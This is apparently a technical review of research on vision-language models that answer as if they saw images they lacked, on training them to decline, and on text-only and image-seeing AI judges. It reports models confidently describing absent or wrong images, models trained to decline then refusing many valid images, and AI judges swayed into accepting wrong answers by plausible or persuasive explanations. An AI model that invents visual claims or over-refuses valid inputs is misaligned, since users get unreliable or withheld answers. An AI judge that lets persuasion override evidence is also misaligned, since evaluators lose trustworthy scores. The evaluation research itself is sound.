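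The cleaning also leaves a skewed set of questions, because it keeps only those that all three models got wrong without the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the cleaning, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. GPT-5.1 probably chose some of the same wrong options again when it had the image. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with scores of models that took no part in the cleaning.

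### When the text rightly carries the answer

A correct answer given without the image can be legitimate. Medical questions often include a patient's history, which may be enough for a good doctor to answer. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to mark whether a person would need the image to answer each benchmark question. Among the examples with mirage-like responses, it marked about half of those from MedXpertQA and 42% of those from MMMU-Pro as answerable from the text alone, compared with only 2% of those from VQA-RAD. A model that answers the MedXpertQA questions without images may just be making good use of the text.

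Asadi and colleagues reply that these benchmarks are meant to measure vision and that a grounded model should ask for the missing image. This is a fair objection to using the benchmarks to measure vision, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the model when the text is enough to answer the question.

*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) is more cautious about medical images that researchers have gradually degraded. It calls it mirage behaviour when a model keeps answering past a chosen threshold, but adds that this alone does not establish that an answer is unsupported or independent of the image.

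There is also direct evidence that images help. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which tests models on real Chinese online medical consultations, adding the images raised the scores of leading models by 14 to 20 points, nearly doubling some of them. Specialised medical models that accept images gained less than 6 points. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

### Running the model twice

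A single response cannot show whether the model used the image, so researchers can run the model again without it and compare the answers. If removing the image does not change how often the model gives each answer, the model is not using the image for that question.

*JMed48k* (2026) applies this to 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. It sorts each model's answers into four groups: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. The overall gain from the images is the second group's share minus the third's. A gain of 10 points could mean that images helped on 10% of the questions and hurt on none, or that they helped on 25% and hurt on 15%.

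Identical answers with and without the image are harder to interpret, because the image may confirm the usual answer. The test is more informative when the image contradicts that answer. Models also vary from run to run, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the model used the image. A model might also respond to the presence of an attachment without using its contents, and swapping in a different image of the same kind would reveal this.

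A text-only judge can use this method if someone else runs the model again without the image and gives the judge both responses. The judge can then compare them for some evidence of whether the image affected the answer, but the comparison doesn't show whether the answer is right.

### Looking inside the model

Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for traces of mirages in the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They reworded each benchmark question four times and ran every version with and without the image. They labeled a response written with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in very similar words without the image, and as genuine if the model, run without the image, noted that the image was missing. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict these labels from the activations.

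In tests with pairs of reworded questions about the same image, probes on the models' main internal pathway were right 57 to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. A classifier that read only the response text was right 45 to 67% of the time. A probe that received the difference between the activations with and without the image did best, at 71 to 97%. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the labels depend on how similar the two responses were. Similar responses probably produce similar activations, so the probe may partly be detecting that similarity.

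The labels also can't establish that a model ignored an image, since a model may look at it and still give the answer it would have guessed. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages come from a false internal picture and others directly from the text. If so, cleaning up a benchmark's wording would address only the mirages that come from text. They call their evidence correlational and have not yet intervened on the activations to test this.

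### Checking the image before answering

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tried to detect mirages before they reach the user. They paired each question with its correct image, another image from the same field, an image from a different field and a black image. They tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, on the resulting 19,004 examples.

With an ordinary prompt, mirage rates ranged from 57.3 to 75.0% of all examples. The highest possible rate was 75.0%, because three quarters of the examples had no suitable image. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but still answered about 76% of those examples without expressing uncertainty. GPT-5.4 did so for about 97%.

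These figures overstate the problem somewhat. The judge, GPT-4o mini, checked only for uncertainty, so it would also count a correct description of the wrong image as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compared a text-only judge of this kind with one that also read a caption of the image the model had received. Across untrained models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images was 70.0 to 97.9% with the text-only judge and 45.0 to 88.2% with the caption-reading judge. The caption-reading judge also agreed better with human labels, though both judges counted too many mirages.

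Miah and colleagues' detector uses CLIP, a separate model that measures how well images and text match. It compares the question with regions of the image at successive layers of CLIP and allows an answer only if the match is strong enough. On its own, the detector cut the mirage rate to 7.5% and let through about 10% of unsuitable inputs. It correctly classified 83.5% of all inputs as related, unrelated or blank. Adding other signals, including the vision-language model's own assessment of the image, brought the mirage rate to between 5.9% and 7.2%.

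Wrong images from the same field were the hardest to detect. On ReXVQA, CLIP's scores distinguished the correct chest X-ray from another no better than chance. The detector also only checks whether the image is relevant to the question, so an answer that passes may still be wrong.

### Training models to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces mirages to the usual training objective. Let A be the answer, Q the question and X the image. The lowest average loss available to a model that uses the image is H(A | Q, X), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given both inputs. For a model that ignores the image, it is H(A | Q). The difference is

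H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, X) = I(A; X | Q)

which is the information that the image adds to the question. For the "Is there a clock" questions, where "yes" is right 98% of the time, the image can add at most 0.14 bits on average. If the answers were evenly split, it could add a full bit. Training on the clock questions therefore gives a model little reason to use the image. Ordinary training data also always include a suitable image, so the loss does not determine what the model should write without one.

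The proposed remedy adds those missing cases. The researchers first trained the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, so that it matched questions with their correct images rather than wrong ones. They then paired each of 3,000 training questions with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. They trained the model to answer normally when given the correct image and to refuse when given any of the other three.

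This lowered the mirage rate in all 15 training runs across ten models, from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. In a separate experiment with one model, training only on correct images raised the rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. The rate was still 77.3% when the training also included examples of refusing unanswerable questions about correct images. The model seems to need examples where it should refuse because of the image.

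Wrong images from the same field remained a problem here too. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on the wrong images. The model therefore can't be relied on to refuse when it is given an X-ray of the wrong patient.

Training to decline also made models refuse valid images. Across the four runs, the share of valid images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to answer about rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, with runs ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. Two runs of InternVL3-8B used the same recipe but gave very different results. One declined 6.2% of valid images and had a 13.5% mirage rate, while the other declined 44.3% and had a 2.9% mirage rate. The second run's accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%.

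Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and refusals after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. For one Qwen run, this cut refusals on valid images from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%. Instructing the untrained model to abstain when evidence was missing worked less well because the model declined 38.0% of valid images, although its mirage rate fell to 7.0%.

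## Replacing the image with text: references, captions and object lists

A model can describe an image that it never received, and a judge that reads only the response may give the description full marks. Researchers therefore usually give a text-only judge a reference to check the response against, such as a short answer, a few captions, a list of objects or a long description. The accuracy of the score then depends on how well the judge compares the response with the reference and how much of the image the reference records. Most published checks measure only how well the judge makes the comparison.

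### Reference answers

For a question with a short answer, the judge receives the question, the stored answer and the model's response, and returns yes or no. *Describe, Don't Ask* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in tests of how well models perceive small details. A program first looks for an option letter or a final line that starts with "Answer:". If it finds neither, Qwen3.8-27B reads the three texts, without the image, and decides whether the response means the same as the stored answer.

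Prompts for open-ended questions add rules for the comparison. The official prompt for VisualProbe, one of the benchmarks in these tests, tells the judge to accept synonyms and paraphrases, pay attention to unit conversions, and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A judge that follows it should accept "150 centimetres" for a stored answer of "1.5 metres", although a program that compares characters would reject it.

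Shen and colleagues checked 400 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. When n random checks turn up no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 3/n, which here is 0.75%. This is good evidence that a current model can match short answers, if the 400 verdicts were a fair sample and the researchers checked their own judge strictly. It does not show whether the stored answers were right.

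### Human captions

Captions need a looser comparison than short answers do. *CLAIR* (Chan, Petryk and colleagues, 2023) asks a language model to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that a captioning model's captions and a set of human-written captions describe the same image, and to give a reason. The paper tests this prompt with GPT-3.5, Claude Instant and PaLM, and also averages their scores.

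They measured agreement with people using Kendall's τ. Take every pair of captions, and let C be the number of pairs that the judge and the human raters put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

On Flickr8K-Expert, where experts rated photograph captions, the averaged score reached 0.627, so it ordered about 81% of pairs as the experts did. Human raters agreed with each other at 0.736, or on about 87% of pairs. The best earlier text-only measure reached 0.495, and the best measure that also used the photograph reached 0.549. On another dataset, MS-COCO, the averaged score was only 0.374, still above the 0.305 of the best measure that used the image.

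CLAIR also ranked five captioning models in the same order as people did. But five models make only ten pairs, and BLEU@4, an old measure that counts shared word sequences, apparently got just one pair wrong.

The judge had much more trouble choosing between two good captions. PASCAL-50S has 4,000 pairs of captions, with people's choices of which was closer to the reference captions. When only one caption fitted the photograph, the averaged score agreed with people 99.8% of the time. When people had written both captions and both fitted, it agreed 57.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. RefCLIP-S, a measure that also uses the photograph, reached 64.5%. Chan and colleagues explain that it's often impossible to tell from the text alone which of two correct captions is better.

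The judge can also miss an error that the references do cover. In one example, the candidate caption describes a boy jumping into "the blue pool water", while several references mention a lake. The judge criticised the candidate for giving too little detail about the pool's location and did not mention the lake. Sometimes the judge refused to give a score because it could not see the image, and the researchers had to ask again.

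*A Novel Evaluation Framework for Image2Text Generation* (2024) points out that CLAIR needs human captions for every image. The paper's framework avoids them by generating an image from the caption being judged and measuring how similar it is to the original, so unlike CLAIR, it needs the original image.

### Captions written for the question

General captions leave out much of what a question may ask about. For *VisIT-Bench*, Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed annotators both the image and the instruction, and asked them to write a caption that would let someone follow the instruction without seeing the image. One instruction asks for a country song title based on the advice printed on a jeep's wheel cover, so the caption quotes the whole inscription, whereas a general caption might mention only the jeep.

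To test whether writing captions for a specific instruction mattered, the researchers had GPT-4 follow the instructions from captions alone. It succeeded in 91% of cases with captions written for the instruction, but in only 31% with captions from BLIP-2, a captioning model tested on 150 images. The annotators knew the instruction, but they were also better than BLIP-2 at recognizing what was in the images, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of knowing the instruction.

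For grading, GPT-4 received the instruction, the caption and two responses, and picked the better response based on factors such as correctness, relevance and fluency. When all five human annotators preferred the same response, GPT-4 agreed with them 94% of the time. Those are probably the easy cases, so agreement across all pairs was presumably lower. The annotators also wrote the captions before any model had responded, so they could foresee what the instruction needed, but not every extra detail that a model might invent.

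### Captions with object boxes

When Liu and colleagues graded LLaVA, they gave GPT-4 five captions and the bounding boxes of objects. The boxes let a judge check claims about details that captions often omit, such as the number of people and where they are standing. In the garage photograph, one person's box runs from 68% to 77% of the way across the picture and takes up about 45% of the picture's height. A judge can work out from these numbers that someone is right of centre, but not what the person is wearing or doing.

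GPT-4 gave LLaVA's answers 85.1% of the score it gave its own, but this does not show whether people would have graded them the same way. *ViP-LLaVA* (2023) ran a text-only GPT-4 judge five times and found a variance of only 0.1 in the overall score. The judge was stable, but a judge that consistently preferred its own style of answer would be just as stable.

### Descriptions from another model

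Human captions are expensive, so a vision-language model can write the description instead. Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with model judges on a 10% sample of their data, with 612 responses to score and 425 pairs to compare. The judge received no information about the image in one condition and a detailed description in the other. The table gives the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and the percentage of pairs, excluding ties, on which the judge agreed with people.

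| Judge | Scores, no image | Scores, description | Pairs, no image | Pairs, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.299 | 0.435 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| Gemini | 0.108 | 0.120 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.223 | 0.154 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.151 | 0.054 | 73.1 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.126 | 0.060 | 53.7 | 55.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that descriptions make language models much better judges. Their numbers support this only for GPT-4V's scores, whose agreement with people rose most of the way to the 0.490 it reached with the images on the full data. The scores of all three text-only models agreed less with people when the models had the description. These models may have been too weak to use a long description well, though the study did not test this.

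The results on pairs are harder to explain. GPT-4V agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs without any information about the image, compared with 77.3% on the full data with the images. The sample may have been easier than the full data, and GPT-4V returned a verdict on only 355 of the 425 pairs, so it may have skipped difficult ones. But the result also suggests that the better response was often recognisable from its wording. If so, agreement with people on such pairs is weak evidence that a judge knows what the image shows.

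It is also unclear which model wrote the descriptions. The account of the method names GPT-4V, but the results section names the three text-only models, which could not have seen the images, so GPT-4V seems much more likely. GPT-4V was one of the six models whose responses the judges graded, so if it misread an image, its description and its response could contain the same mistake. The judge would then raise the score because the two agreed. Descriptions offered by debaters carry a similar risk.

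### Human raters who read only the captions

Text can also replace video and sound. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe 500 clips, half of which had a soundtrack that did not fit the picture. One clip shows a black bird on a wire, but its soundtrack is a man talking over running water. A model that reports birdsong has guessed the sound from the picture.

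A text-only judge, Qwen3-32B, compared each description with reference captions and gave it separate scores from 0 to 1 for sound and picture. People wrote the sound captions, while GPT-4.1 wrote the picture captions and the researchers corrected them where necessary.

To check the judge, two graduate students rated 200 of the descriptions using the same rubric. Like the judge, they had only the texts, not the clips. The Spearman correlation between their ratings and the judge's, which measures how similarly the two sets rank the descriptions, was 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for the picture.

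This agreement shows that the judge compares descriptions with captions much as careful readers do, but it can't show that the scores are right about the clips. Suppose a clip contains a faint siren, the caption omits it, and a model correctly reports it. The judge is prompted to penalise invented sounds, so the judge and the students would probably both wrongly mark the siren as an error. Selvakumar and colleagues found that the clips tended to have simple visual scenes and that GPT-4.1's captions needed few corrections, so the captions may omit visual details less often than sounds.

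The way the researchers chose the 200 descriptions probably raised the correlation too. Half came from clips with a replaced soundtrack, where descriptions generally scored much lower for sound. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, averaged 23% on these clips and 60% on the unaltered ones. A judge that could only tell the two kinds of clip apart would therefore show some correlation with the students' scores. Spearman's correlation also depends only on how the descriptions are ranked, so a judge that scored every description 0.2 too high would get the same result.

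The human choices in PASCAL-50S have a similar limitation, since people there also compared captions with other captions. The expert ratings in Flickr8K-Expert are better evidence because the experts could see the photographs. A more informative test for the clips would have some raters watch them and others read only the captions, then count how often the two groups disagreed about the same claim.

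### Claims that the text does not cover

Suppose a response makes ten claims about an image, three of them false, and a judge can confirm or refute 40% of the claims from the reference text. If the text is as likely to settle a false claim as a true one, the judge will on average refute 1.2 false claims and confirm 2.8 true ones, leaving 1.8 false and 4.2 true claims undecided.

| | Covered | Not covered | Total |
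|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7 |
| False claims | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 |

A lenient judge rejects only the claims that the reference contradicts. It catches 1.2 of the three false claims, and about 80% of the claims it accepts are true, compared with 70% of all the claims. A strict judge rejects every claim that the reference does not support. It catches all three false claims but also rejects 4.2 true ones, so most of the claims it rejects are true.

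In general, for n claims of which a share f is false, and a reference that covers a share c of them,

false claims that the lenient judge catches = c · f · n

true claims that the strict judge rejects = (1 − c) · (1 − f) · n

Only a reference that covers more of the response would improve either number. A more capable judge would not help, because both formulas already assume that the judge compares the texts perfectly.

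The better policy depends on how harmful each mistake is. In the example, an uncovered claim is false with probability 0.3. Rejecting it makes sense only if accepting a false claim is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as harmful as rejecting a true one. That could easily be true of a radiology report, but probably not of a caption on a holiday photograph.

Detecting that a response contains an error is easier than finding every error. If a response makes three false claims and the reference covers each independently with probability 0.4, it covers at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. For a response with a single false claim, the probability is 40%.

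These numbers are probably optimistic, because captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture. If a response says that a dog is asleep under the car, most captions will neither confirm nor contradict it. Suppose the reference covers half of the true claims and a sixth of the false ones. Overall coverage is still 40%, but the lenient judge now catches only 0.5 false claims on average.

An object list can help because an object's absence from the list may be evidence that it isn't in the image. If annotators drew a box around every person in the photograph, a judge can reject a claim that there is one more. The judge can't reject that claim just because a caption doesn't mention the person.

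A model loses nothing by adding details missing from the reference if the judge is lenient, but a strict judge penalises such details even when they are accurate. The judge's policy matters more when developers use captions to compute training rewards. Longer answers may also score higher for other reasons. When Chen and colleagues lengthened answers without changing their intent, the average score rose by 0.6 points with GPT-4V and 0.75 with Gemini on a five-point scale.

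### Asking the judge only to copy the answer

The coverage problem mostly disappears if the judge has to check only one claim and the reference is enough to decide it. Shen and colleagues go further in their prompt for ZoomGainBench, a benchmark of small details in large images. The judge only copies out the final answer, and fixed rules compare it with the stored one. The prompt tells the judge that it does not see the image and must not decide whether the answer is right.

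The instructions depend on the type of question. For multiple choice, the judge returns a letter, even if the response gives the text of the option. For counting, it returns digits, so "three" in any language becomes 3. For text read from the image, it must copy the response's transcription character for character, so that it doesn't correct a misread word and give the tested model credit for it. If the response refuses or doesn't settle on an answer, the judge returns "NONE". The rules then require an exact match for options and counts, and give partial credit for nearly correct transcriptions.

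In the formulas above, this amounts to setting c to 1, because the reference always covers the only claim that counts. But the score ignores the rest of the response. If the stored answer is 7, a model that reports seven blue boats beside a lighthouse and answers 7 gets full marks, even if the boats are red and there is no lighthouse. The score therefore measures how often final answers are right, but it is a poor measure of the explanations or of whether the answers are grounded. The method also can't grade captions or advice, which have no final answer to copy out.

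### When the reference is wrong

A judge that compares texts perfectly will still score answers against any mistakes in the reference. In VisIT-Bench, GPT-4 wrote the reference responses from human captions, and annotators then checked them. For instructions about a single image, they traced errors to the caption in 3.6% of cases and to GPT-4's response in 3.8%. For instructions about several images, the figures were 6.0% and 30.0%. Bitton and colleagues removed the faulty cases, but a benchmark without such a check would have kept them.

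Model-written reference answers can be much worse when the model has to read the image itself. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers to image-only questions, with 98.3% agreement on whether an answer was correct. If the reviewers were right, a flawless model would have scored only 57.2% against the original answers, even with a perfect judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote those answers, was also one of the models tested, and any model that repeated its mistakes would have earned credit for them. The researchers scored models against the human-verified answers, which should have removed most of this problem.

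The reviewers accepted 57.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's original answers, but when the model later answered the same questions in the test, the text-only judge marked only 35.9% correct. Some of this gap could come from matching errors. The judge's prompt requires numbers to match exactly or be equivalent, and the paper recommends a scorer that allows some tolerance for numeric and spatial answers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have been more likely to answer correctly while it was composing the question, or it may have answered differently the second time. To separate these causes, someone would need to check a sample of the rejected answers against the images.

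## Judges that have the image but follow the text

Giving a judge the image lets it check claims that a caption or stored answer leaves out. The image helps less than one might expect, though, because judges that have it still rely heavily on the text.

### Same answers, different explanations

Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations made judges reject fewer wrong answers. They used their own benchmark, JUPE, whose questions concern medical images, charts, and pictures that models tend to invent details about. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 of the questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong.

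Fourteen vision-language models, from the small Qwen3-VL-2B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the answers. Each judge received the image but no reference, and rated every answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. Either "incorrect" rating counted as a rejection.

GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the explanations. For a plain justification, it looked at the image and explained in 80 to 100 words why the answer was right. The step-by-step reasoning was what it had written while answering the question. For the persuasive arguments, it rewrote that reasoning with one of 41 techniques, such as threats, compliments or appeals to experts. The two controls were a generic paragraph that mentions "key visual elements" without naming any, and the reasoning for a different question in the same field.

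The table gives the percentage of answers that the judges rejected, averaged over all 14.

| Text added to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Generic paragraph | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Reasoning for another question | 74.5 | 54.0 |

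Cai and colleagues call the effect of the plausible explanations *plausibility capture*. The generic paragraph did not cause it, so extra words are not enough, and the explanation apparently has to support the particular answer. The generic paragraph also ends with a statement of only "moderate confidence", which may have made the judges slightly warier.

Showing the judges reasoning for a different question made them much more likely to reject an answer. They rejected more than half of the correct answers, even though those answers and their images had not changed.

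### Persuasion adds little

Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. Three models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added, and their ratings did not correlate with the drop in rejections. When the writer could see the image, threats lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 15.2 points, and a technique that only packs in information lowered it by 14.4 points. Filtering out manipulative language would therefore probably leave most of the problem in place.

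Even when a judge had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36 to 39% of the time when the answer came with a plausible explanation. It did so 10% of the time with the generic paragraph, a rough estimate of how often such verdicts change for other reasons.

Persuasive explanations also swayed the judges on questions they could answer themselves. GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions. When the judges answered these questions directly, they were right 93.2% of the time. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. This drop is smaller than on the main questions, so knowing the answer seems to offer some protection.

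Marking the image can lead judges to reject fewer wrong answers. On 120 questions about everyday photographs, 12 of the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers given without an explanation and 57.5% of those given with a plain justification. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the figure fell to 50.3%. The box correctly showed where the object was, but that did not make the object the right answer to the question.

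### Separating skill from leniency

Plausible explanations made the judges reject both wrong and correct answers less often. The judges may have become worse at telling the two apart, or they may have lowered their threshold for accepting any answer. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities.

Suppose a judge's impression of how correct an answer is can be expressed as a number. For wrong answers, these numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For correct answers, they follow the same curve shifted upwards by a distance d′, called *discriminability*. The judge accepts an answer if its number is above a threshold c, called the *criterion*, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. A judge with a larger d′ separates correct from wrong answers better, and a judge with a lower c accepts more of both.

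Let W be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and K the share of correct answers that it rejects. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative values. Then

d′ = z(W) − z(K)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(K)]

With the average rates for answers without an explanation, this gives

d′ = z(0.424) − z(0.233) = −0.192 + 0.729 = 0.54

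c = ½ (−0.192 − 0.729) = −0.46

With plain justifications, it gives

d′ = z(0.297) − z(0.126) = −0.533 + 1.146 = 0.61

c = ½ (−0.533 − 1.146) = −0.84

The judges already leaned towards accepting answers, and the justifications made them much more lenient. Their ability to tell correct from wrong answers was poor to begin with and barely changed. On an even mix of correct and wrong answers, a judge with a d′ of 0.54 and a neutral criterion would be right about 61% of the time. The questions were hard for many of the judges, which answered only 52.1% of them correctly on average.

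Cai and colleagues calculate d′ and c for each judge and then average the results, which gives slightly different numbers because z is not linear. By their method, plain justifications lowered c by an average of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50) and raised d′ by 0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26). The shift in c is therefore well established, but discriminability could have risen or fallen modestly.

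### How explanations inflate scores

The judges' overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% without explanations to between 56.4 and 56.7% with plausible ones, because they accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

A score based on how often the judge accepts a model's answers has no such protection. Suppose that one model is always right but gives only short answers. At the average rates, the judges would accept 76.7% of them. Another model is right only 40% of the time but justifies every answer. The judges would accept 87.4% of its correct answers and 70.3% of its wrong ones, for a score of

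0.4 × 87.4 + 0.6 × 70.3 = 77.1%

The model that is usually wrong would score slightly higher than the one that is always right. The average rates may not apply exactly to other models and questions, but the example shows how large the effect could be when some models explain more than others.

The effect may be larger when the answer and explanation appear in one response, as they usually do. Most of the experiments put them in separate fields. When the researchers merged them for six open models, a plain justification raised the average rating of wrong answers by 22.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.1 points in the separate format.

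### The judges that resisted

Two of the 14 judges did not become more lenient. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 67.7% when they came with a plain justification. Its criterion rose by about the same small amount with plausible explanations as with the generic paragraph, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on it. On the photographs, it rejected wrong answers at a rate within two percentage points of the original 92.5%.

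GPT-5.6 Luna also rejected more wrong answers, up from 28.1% to 38.5%, and became better at telling them from correct ones. But it started close to chance, with a d′ of about 0.17, and the generic paragraph also improved its d′, for reasons that are unclear. On the photographs, Luna's rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with a plain justification, so its resistance on the main questions may not generalize.

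The open models were more susceptible. The rate at which they rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average, and Qwen3-VL-2B's fell from 66.7% to 27.1%. All the judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, which may have made the proprietary ones more vulnerable than they would be with more reasoning. Reasoning step by step before the verdict helped six open models only slightly. Explanations raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points with this reasoning, compared with about 14 without it.

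### Warning the judge

The researchers also tried adding one sentence to the prompts of ten judges. Without it, the judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation and 24.4% of those with persuasive arguments. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the second rate to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive had almost no effect, as did asking them to summarize it.

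The conservative instruction mostly moved the criterion partway back. It helped Gemma 3-12B most, raising its rejection of wrong answers from 25.8% to 48.5%, but its rejection of correct answers also rose, from 9.8% to 24.8%. InternVL3.5-8B became slightly worse at rejecting wrong answers. Teams using such an instruction would need to test it on their own judge.

The instruction to work out an answer first may not have been tested fairly, because the prompt still required the judges to output only a letter. They could not write out their own answer to compare with the one they were judging.

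### Blank and swapped images

Cai and colleagues tested whether 11 judges used the images by replacing them with blank ones. Without explanations, d′ computed from the average rates fell from about 0.46 with the real images to 0.14 with blank ones, so the images were clearly helping. But some judges stopped using them once an explanation was present. For example, with plain justifications, InternVL3.5-8B rejected 10.4% of wrong answers when it had the image and 11.5% when the image was blank.

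Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, ran similar tests on 26 models with 1,804 examples. The judges scored responses from 1 to 10, first with the correct inputs and then with a black image, an unrelated image or other changes. If the original score is y and the new score is ŷ, the measure is

(y − ŷ)₊ / (y − 1)

where the plus sign means that any increase counts as zero. This is the share of the available points that the judge takes away. A judge that lowers a score from 8 to 6 takes away 2 of 7 points, or 0.29. A good judge should take away nearly all of them when the evidence is missing or belongs to something else.

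| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Leading models differ widely, and training a model specifically as a judge, as with LLaVA-Critic, did not solve the problem. The measure also ignores increases, so random variation in the scores makes the smallest values look slightly better than they are.

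The judges were much better at noticing problems in the text than in the image. When the researchers swapped the question for an unrelated one, the judges deducted 0.98 of the available points on average, nearly twice what they deducted for a swapped image.

A judge may score without evidence only because the prompt asks for a number, so Lee and colleagues let three judges decline to score. The judges declined between 6.5% and 26.1% of the time, and the overall results changed little. More explicit instructions to inspect the question, then the image, then the response raised the average reliability score from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but barely raised it for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

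Khanbayov and Kurban found a different pattern when they replaced images with blank or unrelated ones. The four proprietary judges they tested changed their verdicts on 77% of examples when the image was blank but on only 57% when it was unrelated. The four general-purpose open models changed theirs on 24% of examples with a blank image and 41% with an unrelated one. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that the proprietary judges respond more to the presence of an image than to what it shows.

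Some unchanged verdicts may be correct. If a response claims that a bar in a chart has the value 55 when it is 40, the claim will probably also be false of an unrelated chart. A judge that rejected the claim for the original chart should reject it again, so an unchanged verdict is weak evidence of whether it looked at the image.

### Making a false claim true

Khanbayov and Kurban's main test, which edits the image so that the correct verdict changes, avoids this difficulty. Let X be the chart with the bar at 40, and F a piece of reasoning that gives the bar's value as 55. They edit the bar to 55, producing an image X̃ on which F is true. They also make a control image X⁺ by re-encoding the original without changing its content. If J is the judge's verdict, the *Verdict Grounding Score* (VGS) is

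VGS = P[J(X̃, F) ≠ J(X, F)] − P[J(X⁺, F) ≠ J(X, F)]

The subtraction removes verdict changes unrelated to the bar. If the verdict changes on 60% of the edited images and 4% of the re-encoded ones, the VGS is 0.56. An image-blind judge scores 0, and a judge that always follows the image scores 1. A judge that always reads the image correctly and then gives the opposite verdict also scores 1, because the score measures whether the judge uses the image, not whether its verdicts are correct.

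A judge that uses images but misses the edit will still read the bar as 40 and reject F, as an image-blind judge might. The VGS therefore can't be higher than the share of edits that change what the judge reads.

### Checking for a false alarm

A second measurement can tell these judges apart. Let T be the correct version of the reasoning, which gives the bar's value as 40. The *grounded-error detection rate* (GEDR) is how often the judge scores T above F on the original image:

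GEDR = P[J(X, T) > J(X, F)]

T and F differ only in one visual claim, and the two values should be equally plausible without the image. A judge that cannot see the image would therefore prefer T at most half the time. A GEDR reliably above one half shows that the judge uses the image.

Under some further assumptions, the two scores also reveal how many edits the judge missed. Let π₁ be the share of original images that the judge reads correctly and π₂ the share of edited images that it reads correctly. The judge prefers T to F when it reads the original correctly, so GEDR = π₁. Its verdict on F changes when it reads the edited image correctly, so the first term of the VGS is π₂. If N is the rate at which verdicts change on the re-encoded images, then VGS = π₂ − N, and

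π₁ − π₂ = GEDR − VGS − N

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets with a procedure called GroundJudge. On the two datasets with at least 100 examples, GEDR was higher than VGS for every judge, by 0.32 on average. In the median case, the judge registered only 54% of the edits whose original attribute it could read. Six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset had a VGS below 0.20 but a GEDR above 0.5, so an auditor relying on VGS would have wrongly concluded that those judges ignored the image.

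The clearest case is Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA, a set of science questions. Its GEDR was 1.00 and its VGS was 0.00, so it preferred the correct reasoning every time but never changed its verdict after an edit. These scores come from only 22 examples, because the researchers discarded others that leaked the answer, but a judge that was guessing would almost never get all 22 right. The VGS is less certain, since a judge that responded to 10% of edits could still show no changes in 22 tries.

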